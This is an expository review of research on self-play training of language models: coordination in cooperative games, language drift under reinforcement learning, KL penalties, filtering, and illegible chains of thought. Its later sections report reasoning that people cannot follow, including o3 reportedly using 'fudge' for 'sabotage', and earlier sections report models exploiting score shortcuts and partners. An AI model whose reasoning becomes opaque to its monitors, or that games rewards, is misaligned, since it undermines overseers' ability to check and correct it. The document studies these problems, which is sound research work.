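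Partners can also score well without understanding each other. Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) studied this in models that process both images and text, in *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*. In their version of a picture-matching game called PhotoBook, each player sees three pictures, talks with the partner to work out which ones they both have, and labels each picture "common" or "different". A pair can earn up to 18 points over three rounds.

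Each of three models played the same 50 games with a copy of itself, and the team compared the results with recorded games between people.

| Players | Score out of 18 | Words per game | Turns per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.6 | 338 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 |

GPT-4.1 came close to the human score, but it wrote long descriptions and was slower than people to settle on shared terms. People exchanged many short messages and used fewer words as the game went on, because they could refer back to descriptions they had already agreed on.

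Some of GPT-4.1's points came from copying. The models often revealed their guesses during the conversation, and their partners changed their own guesses to match. This works only when the correct labels are the same for both players, as they were in 56 of 150 rounds. GPT-4.1 scored 1.10 points more in those rounds than in the others, while people scored less than 0.1 more. If GPT-4.1 had scored in every round what it averaged when the labels differed, its total would have been about 13.8, and its gap from the human score would have been about 2.8 points instead of 1.6.

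Telling the models not to share guesses cut the advantage from 1.10 points to 0.26. These models had no self-play training on the game, but training on the score alone could easily make the problem worse. Filtering for high-scoring games would keep those in which copying happened to work. The trained model might then repeat the copying with a person whose pictures need different labels.

Imai and colleagues did not test the models with human partners. People might have corrected the copying, as they corrected GPT-3.5's early mistakes in Deal or No Deal.

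### Training with simulated people

If a copy of the agent is too uniform a partner, designers can have language models play different kinds of people. *CollabBench* (2026) does this in two cooperative games. In one, two players search a house for a set of objects and bring them to the same place. The other is Overcooked with messaging added. The partners follow profiles based on personality traits and on behaviour in earlier simulated games. For example, one partner may be anxious and indecisive and send many messages.

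These profiles made cooperation harder, increasing the number of steps in the household game by 9.3% and lowering the Overcooked score by 23.1% compared with ordinary partners. This is evidence against the population hypothesis, since a model that already behaved like many different people should have been less affected. It isn't decisive, because some profiles describe players who hesitate or avoid communication, and such partners would lower the score even if they all behaved alike.

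The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with partners that followed profiles. The reward combined success in the game with a judge's view of how helpful, trustworthy and empathetic the model was, plus a bonus for sending messages. The average number of steps in the household game fell from 84.5 to 71.6 with the model in one seat, and from 90.0 to 63.7 with it in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 simulated the test partners too, and they weren't very unfamiliar, because the training profiles for this game were slightly altered versions of the test profiles.

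A comparison run used standard self-play without the profiles. The model became much more efficient, but it gradually stopped communicating and treated the task as a single-player game. The household game allows this because each player can search and carry things alone. Silence may be a good strategy when talking takes time and the partner is a capable copy, but it is a worse one with a person who wants to know what the other player is doing.

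In a small study, fifteen people played the household game with the original model, the fully trained model, and a version trained without the social part of the reward. Both trained versions needed significantly fewer steps than the original. People rated the fully trained model highest for helpfulness, trustworthiness and empathy, and described the version without the social reward as efficient but cold. The study didn't include the model trained by standard self-play, so it is unclear how people would have rated its silence.

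A model may also accept bad advice, and partner-aware training addresses this weakness. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) illustrates this with a logic puzzle. Players see cards marked U, S, 8 and 9, and must decide which to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. The right cards are U and 9. If a partner suggests 8, the model should explain why that card can't disprove the rule.

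The method gives the model the same conversation twice, once as it happened and once with an added statement that the partner's suggestion will not help. Training penalizes the KL divergence between the model's responses in the two cases, to teach it to judge the suggestion on its merits. A model that accepted every suggestion despite the warning would also avoid this penalty, so the task reward is still needed to teach it which suggestions are good. Training worked better with a moderate penalty than with a very weak or very strong one.

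Nath and Krishnaswamy trained Llama-3-8B this way and tested it in 100 conversations on each of two tasks. When the task was to work out the weights of blocks, it scored 14.06 on a measure that combines correct conclusions with agreement, while the next best method scored 9.56. On the card puzzle, the scores were 0.88 and 0.82. But every test partner was GPT-4o with the same prompt, and GPT-4o had also played both roles in the conversations used as training data. The results therefore show better cooperation with one familiar type of partner. The researchers leave tests with people and more varied partners to future work.

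Among these studies, *CollabLLM* (2025) reports the largest human trial of a collaborator trained with simulated partners. The method simulates how a conversation might continue after each possible response and rewards responses that lead to a better result later. This teaches the model to ask what a user wants when a request is unclear. In simulation, its task performance was 18.5% higher than that of the comparison models, and language-model judges rated its interactivity 46.3% higher. In the trial with 201 people, it raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time users spent by 10.4%.

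Practice with simulated users can therefore produce gains that people notice. The human and simulated results measure different things, so they don't show how much of the improvement carried over to people. This also wasn't strictly self-play, because the simulated user and the assistant had different roles and the aim was to train the assistant.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies trains a language model by self-play several times and pairs the separate runs with each other and with people. R3D2 comes closest to pairing separate runs with each other, but it chooses from a fixed set of moves and has no human results. Liao and colleagues report human results for a model that writes freely, but not how separately trained versions of it play together.

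A direct test would use a cooperative game with an exact score and several possible conventions. Researchers would train several runs from the same pretrained model, changing only the random seed. They would then measure the gap

average of J(πᵢ, πᵢ) − average of J(πᵢ, πⱼ), with i ≠ j,

where πᵢ and πⱼ are the policies from different runs. They would need to measure it before training as well, because the untrained model may already vary from one game to the next. Runs that start from different pretrained models would make the test harder, since they don't all inherit the same habits.

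The games with people would have to take place at several points in training, because a score that rises at first can fall later. Language models trained by the same method could all settle on a way of talking that no person uses, much as Other-Play agents in Hanabi all settled on number hints. Games with people would reveal this problem, but pairing the runs would not, because the gap between them would be close to zero.

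## Why can self-play pull agents away from human language, and what prevents it?

Most games score what the players do after they talk, so two players who swap the meanings of their words in the same way still get the same score. Suppose Ana needs either a hat or a book, and only Ben can pass it to her. She sends him one word, "hat" or "book", and both get 1 point if he passes the right item.

| | Ben reads the words normally | Ben reads them swapped |
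|---|---|---|
| Ana uses the words normally | 1 | 0 |
| Ana swaps them | 0 | 1 |

English and the swapped code both earn a perfect score. The difference appears only when Ana uses the code with a stranger, who passes her the wrong item every time.

The same holds for any number of messages. Let s(m | o) be the probability that the speaker sends message m after seeing o, and l(a | m) the probability that the listener responds with action a. If o comes up with probability p(o), the average reward is

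the sum of p(o) · s(m | o) · l(a | m) · R(o, a) over all o, m and a.

If both players relabel their messages using the same one-to-one list, the terms of this sum change order but the total stays the same. Ten messages allow 10!, or about 3.6 million, such lists. English is only one of the resulting languages, and the reward does not favor it. This holds only if any penalty for sending a message is the same for all messages and nobody outside the pair has to understand them.

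This explains why agents that invent a language don't arrive at English, but not why agents that start with English would leave it. In the table, a player who swaps the words when the other player doesn't loses the point. But in self-play, the listener is learning too. If the speaker sometimes uses the wrong word, the listener can learn what it stands for, and the mistake then no longer lowers the score. Some departures from English may even raise the score, for instance if the speaker drops words that only a human reader needs.

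### Agents that learn to talk from scratch

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) trained two agents that had never seen human language. A-Bot sees an object with a colour, a shape and a line style. Each attribute has four possible values, which makes 64 objects. Q-Bot can't see the object but knows which two attributes it has to find out. Q-Bot sends one symbol, A-Bot answers with one, and they repeat this once before Q-Bot guesses the two attributes. Both agents get 1 point if both guesses are right and lose 10 points otherwise.

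The agents trained on 80% of the objects. The table gives the share of games in which Q-Bot then guessed both attributes correctly.

| Q-Bot's symbols | A-Bot's symbols | A-Bot remembers the first round | Familiar objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

When each agent had 64 symbols, A-Bot mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pair of symbols. A new object had no pair yet, so the agents usually failed on it.

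The agents did not use the second vocabulary for ordinary descriptions, although it had one question symbol for each attribute and one answer symbol for each value. Q-Bot conveyed its whole task in its first symbol, and A-Bot's second answer had no meaning apart from its first. The symbols took on stable meanings only when Kottur's team cut A-Bot's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. Q-Bot then used the symbol X to ask about colour, and the answer 1 to that question always meant blue.

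The test had fewer than 80 cases, from about 13 new objects and six possible tasks, so the percentages are rough. The perfect scores on familiar objects are more informative, because agents achieved them with three quite different languages. Kottur and colleagues conclude that a language built from reusable parts was only one of several optimal solutions, and that the agents tended to find the others. Even the third language was unreadable without a dictionary, since only the agents' habit connects "1" to blue.

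### The negotiators that "invented a language"

In Deal or No Deal, Lewis and colleagues first trained a model to imitate human negotiations in English, then improved it with reinforcement learning against a second copy. When they updated both copies, the language diverged from English. They therefore stopped updating the second copy and made one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates.

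The paper, published in June 2017, mentions this divergence only to explain why the partner stayed fixed, but news stories that summer claimed that the chatbots had invented a secret language and that Facebook had shut them down in alarm. Agents could develop an unreadable code without trying to be secretive, because the reward depended on points and not on using English. The agents that Lewis's team later tested with people wrote English, and few of those people seemed to realize that they were negotiating with a machine.

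Perplexity on messages written by people, which is lower when a model predicts them better, rose from 5.47 for the imitation model to 5.86 after reinforcement learning. The increase is small, and some of it may reflect different decisions about what to ask for rather than worse English.

### The translators that stopped writing English

Drift is easier to measure in translation. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) describes a game in which one agent translates a French sentence into an English message, and a second agent translates that message into German. The first agent's reward increases with the probability the second gives to the correct German sentence, regardless of whether the message is good English. The second agent learns to translate whatever message it receives.

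Both agents had learned to translate from transcripts of talks before the game began. They then played with captions for about 30,000 pictures. The captions also exist in English, so Lee's team could check the messages against them. BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, gave these scores:

| Training | English message | German result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
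| Only the second agent learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents learn | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both learn, with a fluency reward | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both learn, with fluency and image rewards | 23.65 | 27.87 |

When both agents learned from the game alone, the German score rose by about 8 points and the English score fell by more than half. The second agent could achieve about three quarters of the German improvement on its own, so that part did not require any drift.

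For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the first agent wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" five more times. The message has no word for "man", but the second agent still produced the German word for it. The first agent also lost much of its English grammar. Where human translations contained "to", it used the word only 22% of the time, compared with 62% after training with both extra rewards.

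In one run, "punk" came to mean "child". The model used it in 15 of the 35 captions whose English version contained "child", although no training text connected the two words. The second agent translated "punk" as the German for "child". This is an example of the relabelling argument in a real system, and the reversed proposals in zero-sum Deal or No Deal are similar.

The agents were small networks that started with poor English, so the size of the drop does not indicate how much current models drift. The game also depends on task-specific human data, because people wrote the German translations that define the reward.

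### Grammar, meaning and use

Human languages also drift. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) points out that people and machines both adapt to what their partners understand. Drift is a problem in self-play because the only partner is another machine.

In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) distinguish three kinds of language drift. They trained a speaker to describe one of two cartoon scenes so that a listener could pick it out.

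Structural drift affects grammar and fluency, as when one speaker produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the word. In semantic drift, words change meaning, as when another speaker used "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift, the agent's partner understands a message differently than a person would, which can happen even when the message is fluent and true.

The table shows how often listeners picked the right scene when the two were similar. Guessing would give 50%.

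| Speaker | Listener trained alongside it | People |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from scratch | 98% | 50% |
| Learned from human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then the game's reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then reward with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and reward at the same time | 94% | 71% |
| Picks one of 20 sentences from a fixed caption model | 83% | 86% |

The speaker that learned from scratch was the best with its own partner but useless to people. More surprisingly, a speaker that had learned English from captions became worse with people after practising the game. Its grammar collapsed, and a language model gave its messages an average log probability of −442, compared with −8.6 for the speaker trained only on captions.

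Lazaridou and colleagues then removed the first two kinds of drift to see whether the third would remain. The speaker could choose only from captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was grammatical and true. When training changed only how the speaker chose captions, people scored 92% and the trained listener scored 88%. When training also changed how both agents processed the pictures, the listener's score rose to 96% and the human score fell to 88%.

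In one game, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat" even though Mike had a hat in both scenes. A person reading the message could only guess which scene it meant, but the trained listener chose correctly. The researchers suggest that the sentence had acquired an extra meaning for the pair, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was darker.

Negotiation agents can drift from human language too. One version of the Deal or No Deal agent, which also simulated the rest of the conversation before each message, sometimes began a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer. Humans usually say those words just before a dialogue ends, so Lewis's team suspect that the agent's simulations predicted its partner would accept. Human partners found this frustrating.

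### Where the remedies get their English

The reward doesn't favor English over another code that works equally well, so every remedy needs another source of English. The remedies differ in what human data they need and for how long.

| Remedy | Human data it uses |
|---|---|
| Supervised updates between games | Human dialogues, captions or translations, throughout training |
| A partner that doesn't learn | The data that trained the partner |
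| A fluency reward | General text or captions, to train a language model |
| An image reward | Pictures with captions |
| A choice among a fixed model's sentences | The captions that trained the fixed model |
| Seeded iterated learning | None after pretraining |
| A KL penalty | Whatever trained the anchor |

Supervised updates on human examples help keep the agent's language close to how people write, but they compete with the game's reward. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, measured this in the translation game. With a small weight on the human examples, the German improved by 11.8 BLEU points but the English deteriorated. A weight 50 times as large preserved the English, but the German improved by only about 9 points. The method also depends on the quality of the human examples and how closely they resemble the task.

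A fixed partner can't learn a new code, so the agent has to keep using words that the partner already knows. But the agent can still learn to exploit the partner's weaknesses. In Deal or No Deal, reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score against the fixed partner from 5.4 points to 7.1. With people, the agent averaged only 4.3 points, while a model that only imitated human dialogues averaged 4.7 and reached a deal more often. The agent had learned to repeat the same demand until its partner gave in, but people often preferred to leave with nothing.

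Lazaridou and colleagues had more success with a fixed listener that had learned from carefully chosen human captions. Using this listener instead of one that learned alongside the speaker raised the human score from 69% to 75% for the speaker with the KL penalty, but lowered it from 71% to 68% for the speaker that learned from captions and reward together.

Lee's team added two rewards for the message itself. The first used a language model to reward more probable English. It restored much of the grammar, but it also made the agent overuse common tokens, especially quotation marks. And because the language model processed only text, a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning could still earn a high reward. The second reward used a model that matched pictures with captions, and was higher if the message fitted the picture. On its own, it barely improved the English, which scored only 14.20.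 Together, the two rewards produced better English and German than the fluency reward alone, and the team found no further cases like "punk".

Both rewards improved the German, so drift isn't always necessary for a higher score. Most codes the agents could try are poor, and the rewards kept the search near one that already worked. But a picture can only be used to check statements about visible things, such as a child sitting on a rock, and not statements about preferences, such as a negotiator not caring about the hats.

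The most successful speakers in Lazaridou's experiments used a fixed caption model to propose 20 sentences about the target scene, and the game's reward trained only the part that chose among them. Keeping the caption model fixed protects the grammar, and the best version reached 86% with people. The method works because the caption model has seen the target, so its proposals are usually relevant. The researchers warn that 20 sentences from a general language model might not include one that suits the situation.

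### Learning from a teacher that has drifted only a little

Seeded iterated learning needs no human examples once the game begins. Lu and colleagues copy the current model, the student, to make a teacher, which plays the game briefly and learns from the reward. The teacher then writes messages for many situations, and the student learns to imitate them for a limited number of steps. The listener adjusts to the student, and the cycle repeats with a new teacher.

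The idea comes from research on how languages pass from one generation to the next. A learner who sees only a few examples picks up regular patterns more easily than isolated oddities, so some oddities disappear. In most cycles, a language model did assign a higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's.

The lengths of both phases matter. In a toy game with 3,125 objects, the student learned little about the task if the teacher practised too briefly, but the teacher's language drifted before the student imitated it if the teacher practised too long. Imitation also had to stay imperfect, because a student that learned to match the teacher's full set of probabilities and trained for too long copied the drift as well.

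In the translation game, ordinary training raised the German score by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its original level. But when Lu's team stopped the cycles partway and returned to ordinary training, the English score soon fell sharply while the German score continued to improve. The method had held back the drift without removing its cause. It also didn't make the messages more accurate, since a program that had to find the right picture from the English did no better than before.

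In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found that models trained with the cycles became worse at predicting text written by people. Training with supervised updates could instead collapse at a late stage. The team combined the two methods, which reduced both problems but again required human examples during the game.

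Rules written by people can also replace human examples. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) train agents for tasks such as hunting prey together on a grid. A program describes what each agent sees in a small vocabulary, for instance by stating that the prey is to the north. The agents learn to produce and understand these descriptions while they learn the task. They performed better and adapted better to new partners than agents that had developed their own communication code. The program ties every word to its correct meaning, but it can only do this for facts that a program can state.

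### What a KL penalty does

The KL penalty is usually the most convenient remedy for a large language model, because the model from before self-play can serve as the anchor. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) derives the policy that perfect training with this penalty would produce.

Let x be a complete text, r(x) its reward, π₀ the anchor policy, and β the strength of the penalty. Training tries to maximize

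J(π) = average of r(x) − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where the average is over texts written by the trained policy π. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(x)/π₀(x)), so the two terms combine into

J(π) = −β · average of ln[π(x) / (π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β))].

The expression under π(x) would be a policy itself if its values added up to 1. Call their total Z, and divide by it to get

π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

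The objective then becomes

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π\*).

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so J is highest when π equals π\*. The ideal policy is therefore proportional to anchor × exp(reward/β). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof. The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the anchor as the initial belief and the reward as the evidence.

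Without the penalty, the ideal policy would give all its probability to the text with the highest reward, even if thousands of others were almost as good. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that a perfect reward doesn't prevent it.

The penalty also settles the case of pure relabelling. For any two texts a and b,

π\*(a)/π\*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

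If English and a code earn the same reward, the last factor is 1, so the odds between them are the same as in the anchor. In theory, this holds for any positive β.

If a code earns slightly more than English, how often the policy uses it depends on β. Suppose the anchor uses plain English with probability 0.99 and a code with probability 0.01, and that English earns a reward of 10 and the code 11. With β = 1, the odds of the code to English are (0.01/0.99) · e¹, or about 0.027, so the ideal policy uses the code 2.7% of the time. With β = 0.1, the last factor becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the policy uses the code 99.6% of the time. The two are equally common at a β of about 0.22. The developer has to choose β without knowing how much a code might earn.

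An anchor probability of 1% is high for an entire code. If the probability were one in a million, β would have to fall below about 0.07 before the code became dominant. The anchor is less likely to prevent small changes, such as a new meaning for a single word.

The formula also treats the reward of each text as fixed, but in self-play it changes as the partner learns. A code gets no reward until the partner understands it, which favours English at first. Once both copies begin to use the code, its reward rises, and the penalty has to offset a stronger incentive to move away from English.

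The penalty has a mixed record. It made Lazaridou's speaker far more grammatical and raised its score with people from 62% to 69%, still below the 78% of the speaker that had never played. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often adds little compared with stopping training once the model has moved the same distance from its anchor. The penalty can raise the training reward without improving the result the designers want. That evidence isn't from cooperative games. Researchers have also applied the penalty to moves instead of words, notably in Diplomacy, with an anchor learned from human games.

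### What filtering does

Filtered behaviour cloning, the method Liao's team used for Deal or No Deal, also anchors the model to its earlier policy, though without an explicit penalty. In an ideal version, the filter keeps every successful conversation, and the model learns to reproduce the distribution of those conversations exactly. Korbak and colleagues treat this kind of filtering as conditioning, where the new policy is the old one given that the conversation succeeds.

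If the old policy succeeds with probability Z, the new one is

π_new(x) = π₀(x)/Z for successful conversations, and 0 for all others.

Each successful conversation becomes 1/Z times as probable as before, so the divergence of the new policy from the old is

KL(π_new‖π₀) = ln(1/Z) = −ln Z.

If the filter accepts any deal, an ideal first round would move GPT-3.5 by about 2.7 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. Liao's team do not report this figure, which is −ln 0.068, calculated from their initial agreement rate of 6.8%. In the example of English and the code, the ideal policy is about 4.6 nats from the anchor with β = 0.1 and 0.01 nats with β = 1.

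A shift of 2.7 nats is modest because it is spread over a whole conversation between two copies of the model. Over 200 tokens, it averages just over 0.01 nats per token. Later rounds move the model less. If 91% of games succeed, a filter that accepts any deal adds only 0.09 nats. The actual training could have moved the model by a larger or smaller amount, since the first round used few records and imitation is never exact.

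Filtering tends to favor the more common of two conventions, and can do so even when the rarer one works far better. Suppose each copy independently uses English in 99% of games and the code in 1%. Two copies using English reach a deal 6.8% of the time, two using the code always do, and a mixed pair never does. Successful games in the code then make up 0.01², or 0.0001, of all games, and successful games in English make up 0.99² · 0.068, or about 0.067. Only 0.15% of the successful games use the code, so the next model will use it less than the first one did. The result would be different if the code were common from the start, or if one copy could pick it up from the other during the conversation.

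A KL penalty and filtering both preserve the starting model's language, including its mistakes, unless those mistakes reduce the reward. Neither checks whether words are used with their correct meaning. If the starting model said "punk" for "child", a KL penalty would discourage it from learning the right word, and filtering would keep successful games that contained the error.

A penalty also treats a helpful choice of words the same as a coded one. Suppose the anchor gives equal probability to five true captions for a scene. A speaker that always picks the caption that best distinguishes the scene from the other one moves ln 5, or about 1.6 nats, from the anchor. So does a speaker that always picks "Mike has a hat" as a private signal for a yellow hat. The difference shows only when a person has to choose the picture from the caption.

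## Do today's pretrained language models drift?

The translation agents that came to use "punk" for "child" were small networks with poor English. Today's language models start out fluent, yet some have lost that fluency in their private reasoning. It is much less clear whether their messages to a partner also drift during cooperative self-play, because researchers have rarely measured this.

### Messages and private reasoning

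In self-play, a sender whose partner never changes must keep using words in ways the partner already understands. If both copies are learning, the meaning of a word can shift for both at once. The same can happen in a chain of thought, because the only reader it needs is the model that wrote it, and that model changes with every training update. Training doesn't penalize the model if a person who reads the text later finds it confusing.

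In practice, chains of thought and messages to a partner overlap. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) points out that other models now use chains of thought too, either to monitor the model that wrote them or to learn from it. Developers also read them to check what a model is doing. But evidence about one kind of text doesn't settle the question for the other, because a model can reason in fragments and then send its partner a clear sentence.

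### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-documented case of reasoning that became hard to read is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained it from a pretrained model without first showing it examples of good reasoning. They rewarded the model only for correct final answers and for following the required format. Its accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

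Guo and colleagues link the mixing to the pretrained model, whose training data was mostly in those two languages. This is at most a mild form of drift, since bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence, and a reader who knows both can follow them.

For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language. The technical report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tests that reward separately on a model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model's language became steadily less consistent during training. Adding it kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but lowered coding scores slightly.

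Results for the larger models are mixed. An intermediate version trained on the readable examples scored only 59.0% on AIME, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. The finished DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%, slightly above R1-Zero, but did worse than R1-Zero on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). The two models differ in too many ways for either result to be attributed to readability.

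DeepSeek's settings also show why a KL penalty may not keep a model's language from drifting. In a 32-billion-parameter version of R1-Zero, the penalty had a weight of only 0.001, and the newest policy replaced the reference model every 400 steps. When the reference model is updated like this, the penalty limits how fast the language can change, but not how far it can eventually drift from the original model's.

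### Illegible reasoning

Some reports describe text much stranger than a mixture of two languages. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, found apparent nonsense inside otherwise valid reasoning. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, report that models did considerably worse when Jose removed the illegible parts. This suggests that the models got some use from text that people couldn't follow.

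Part of that evidence did not replicate. Jose ran DeepSeek-R1 on an outside company's servers, gave it 100 difficult science questions, and had GPT-4o grade how illegible each chain of thought was. A later research note, *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, repeats the experiment with the same code but a different company's servers. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.28. No chain of thought scored above 5, whereas 29.4% of Jose's had scored above 7. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40.3% to 28.8% overall and from 78% to 48% on the questions that had produced the worst gibberish.

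The most likely explanation is that the original servers were running the model incorrectly. In a reply to the note, Jose accepts that faulty setups contaminated his results and that his paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. He still finds other results in the paper interesting, including signs that models make some use of illegible text. He adds that such text may help a model, but less than clear reasoning would have.

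Other examples don't depend on those servers. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage of GPT-5's reasoning, from an evaluation by the research organization METR, that contains fragments such as "Ear illusions." *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's o3 consistently uses "fudge" to mean "sabotage" in its reasoning. This is semantic drift, which a check for grammar or vocabulary would miss. These examples show that strange reasoning occurs in capable models, but not how often it occurs or which part of training caused it.

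### What the drift theorems prove

Sullivan and Koller offer a general explanation. They compare reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates a fixed set of worked solutions. They treat a model as a distribution π over pairs of a chain of thought and an answer, and define its language drift as

LD(π) = the average over prompts x of KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x)),

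where P is the distribution of what people would write. Nobody knows P, so nobody can calculate the drift of a real model, but the definition is enough for proofs. It takes the two distributions in the opposite order from the usual KL penalty. As a result, drift becomes very large if the model almost never writes something that a person might write.

With this definition, Sullivan and Koller prove that outcome-only reinforcement learning permits unlimited drift. They construct a series of models that put more and more probability on the chain of thought people would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer. The drift grows without limit, but the reward never falls below its starting value because it depends only on the answer.

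This shows that the reward does nothing to prevent drift, but not that training will take such a path. The proof is also less relevant to readability than it seems, because it would work with any single text. A model that always wrote the clearest possible explanation would also have infinite drift, because it would never write anything else.

For supervised fine-tuning, they prove that drift has a finite limit. The training loss is the average of −ln π over texts drawn from the dataset's distribution, which they assume gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. They also assume that the loss never rises during training, so the model can't come close to ruling out any text, because that would make the loss very large. The limit can still be high. It depends on the starting model and on how far the dataset is from human language, since a model trained on gibberish would learn to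 write gibberish.

Filtered behaviour cloning resembles supervised fine-tuning in that each round trains the model to imitate a set of texts, but the model writes those texts itself, and they change every round. The theorem gives a separate limit for each round, and these limits can grow from one round to the next. The filter also removes failed games completely, which breaks the assumption that every text keeps some probability. The theorem therefore does not rule out drift in the kind of self-play that Liao and colleagues used, where a reversed way of writing proposals did spread under the zero-sum reward.

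Sullivan and Koller prove that any limit on drift, however loose, lowers the highest reward a model can reach. They conclude that developers may be unable to keep reasoning readable without losing performance.

The theorem doesn't establish this, because it counts a change in the answers as drift even when the reasoning stays the same. In the proof, the best possible model has infinite drift simply because it never gives a wrong answer and people sometimes do.

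Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, while a model makes a mistake only once in a million attempts but writes its correct answers just as people do. The model's drift is about 1.06 nats. If it makes a mistake once in a trillion attempts, the drift is about 2.4 nats. The drift keeps rising as mistakes become rarer, even though all of the model's correct reasoning is still the sort that people write.

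The theorem doesn't hold if the KL divergence is computed in the order that the usual penalty uses. If people solve a problem 90% of the time, a model that is always right and otherwise writes as successful people do is then only −ln 0.9, or about 0.11 nats, from human language. If people solve it once in 1,000 attempts, the distance is about 6.9 nats. Any limit above that distance allows a perfect score.

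Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the answers alone can account for the drift. They respond with a task that people usually get wrong. If a model kept people's mistaken reasoning but started giving correct answers, the words in that reasoning would no longer mean what they used to. That is true, but the model could also write correct reasoning that people seldom come up with. A new mathematical proof is very improbable as human writing, but mathematicians can still read it. The definition doesn't distinguish text that people are unlikely to write from text they can't understand.

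### Three small models and school mathematics

Sullivan and Koller's experiment measures readability more directly. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. For each model, they did five runs of outcome-only reinforcement learning and five of supervised fine-tuning, with different random seeds.

To test a chain of thought, they cut it off at ten points, from the start to 90% of the way through. Three other small models then guessed which answer it was leading to, without seeing the question. A guess counted as correct if it matched the first model's answer, even when that answer was wrong. In a second test, the other four runs of the same model with the same kind of training made the guesses.

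The last two columns of the table give the area under the curve for the difference between the two methods across the cut-off points. A negative number means reinforcement learning produced text that was harder to follow. The first number in each cell is for the best version from each run, and the second is for versions with similar accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, reinforcement learning | Accuracy, supervised | Difference, other models as readers | Difference, sibling runs as readers |
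|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.24 / −0.28 | −0.17 / −0.15 |
| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.17 / −0.18 | −0.09 / −0.14 |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.56 / 0.39 |

Reinforcement learning made Llama's and Gemma's reasoning harder to follow than supervised training did, but it had almost no such effect on Qwen. Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference to how new the task was to each model. Before training, the models kept going after they answered and made up more questions. Qwen's first answer was correct in 41% of cases, and its last answer was correct in another 20%, so about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma rarely gave a correct answer at any point, so they had to learn new behaviour and may have picked up new language habits in the process.

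This explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to test it well, and Qwen may differ from the other two in more than arithmetic ability. Sullivan and Koller also attribute Gemma's smaller drift to the task being too hard for it to learn much. If drift can be low both when a task is too easy and when it is too hard, the theory needs a way to predict whether a given task will be too easy, too hard or in between.

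The measure is also open to doubt. No people took part as readers, and the published examples of reasoning after reinforcement learning are wordy but mostly readable. Llama often restated the facts of the problem one at a time, as in "The number of customers he has on Tuesday is 8." A reader who saw only the first half of such a text would have fewer calculations to go on, and might guess worse even if every sentence was clear.

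Some examples show a change in meaning. In one problem, a groomer charges $100 before a discount, and the trained Llama model wrote that "the cost of the dog" was $100. In another, it wrote "2 - 25 = 23" for "2 fewer than 25". It reached the right answer both times. The reversed subtraction does no harm if the model always reads it the same way, but it could mislead other readers.

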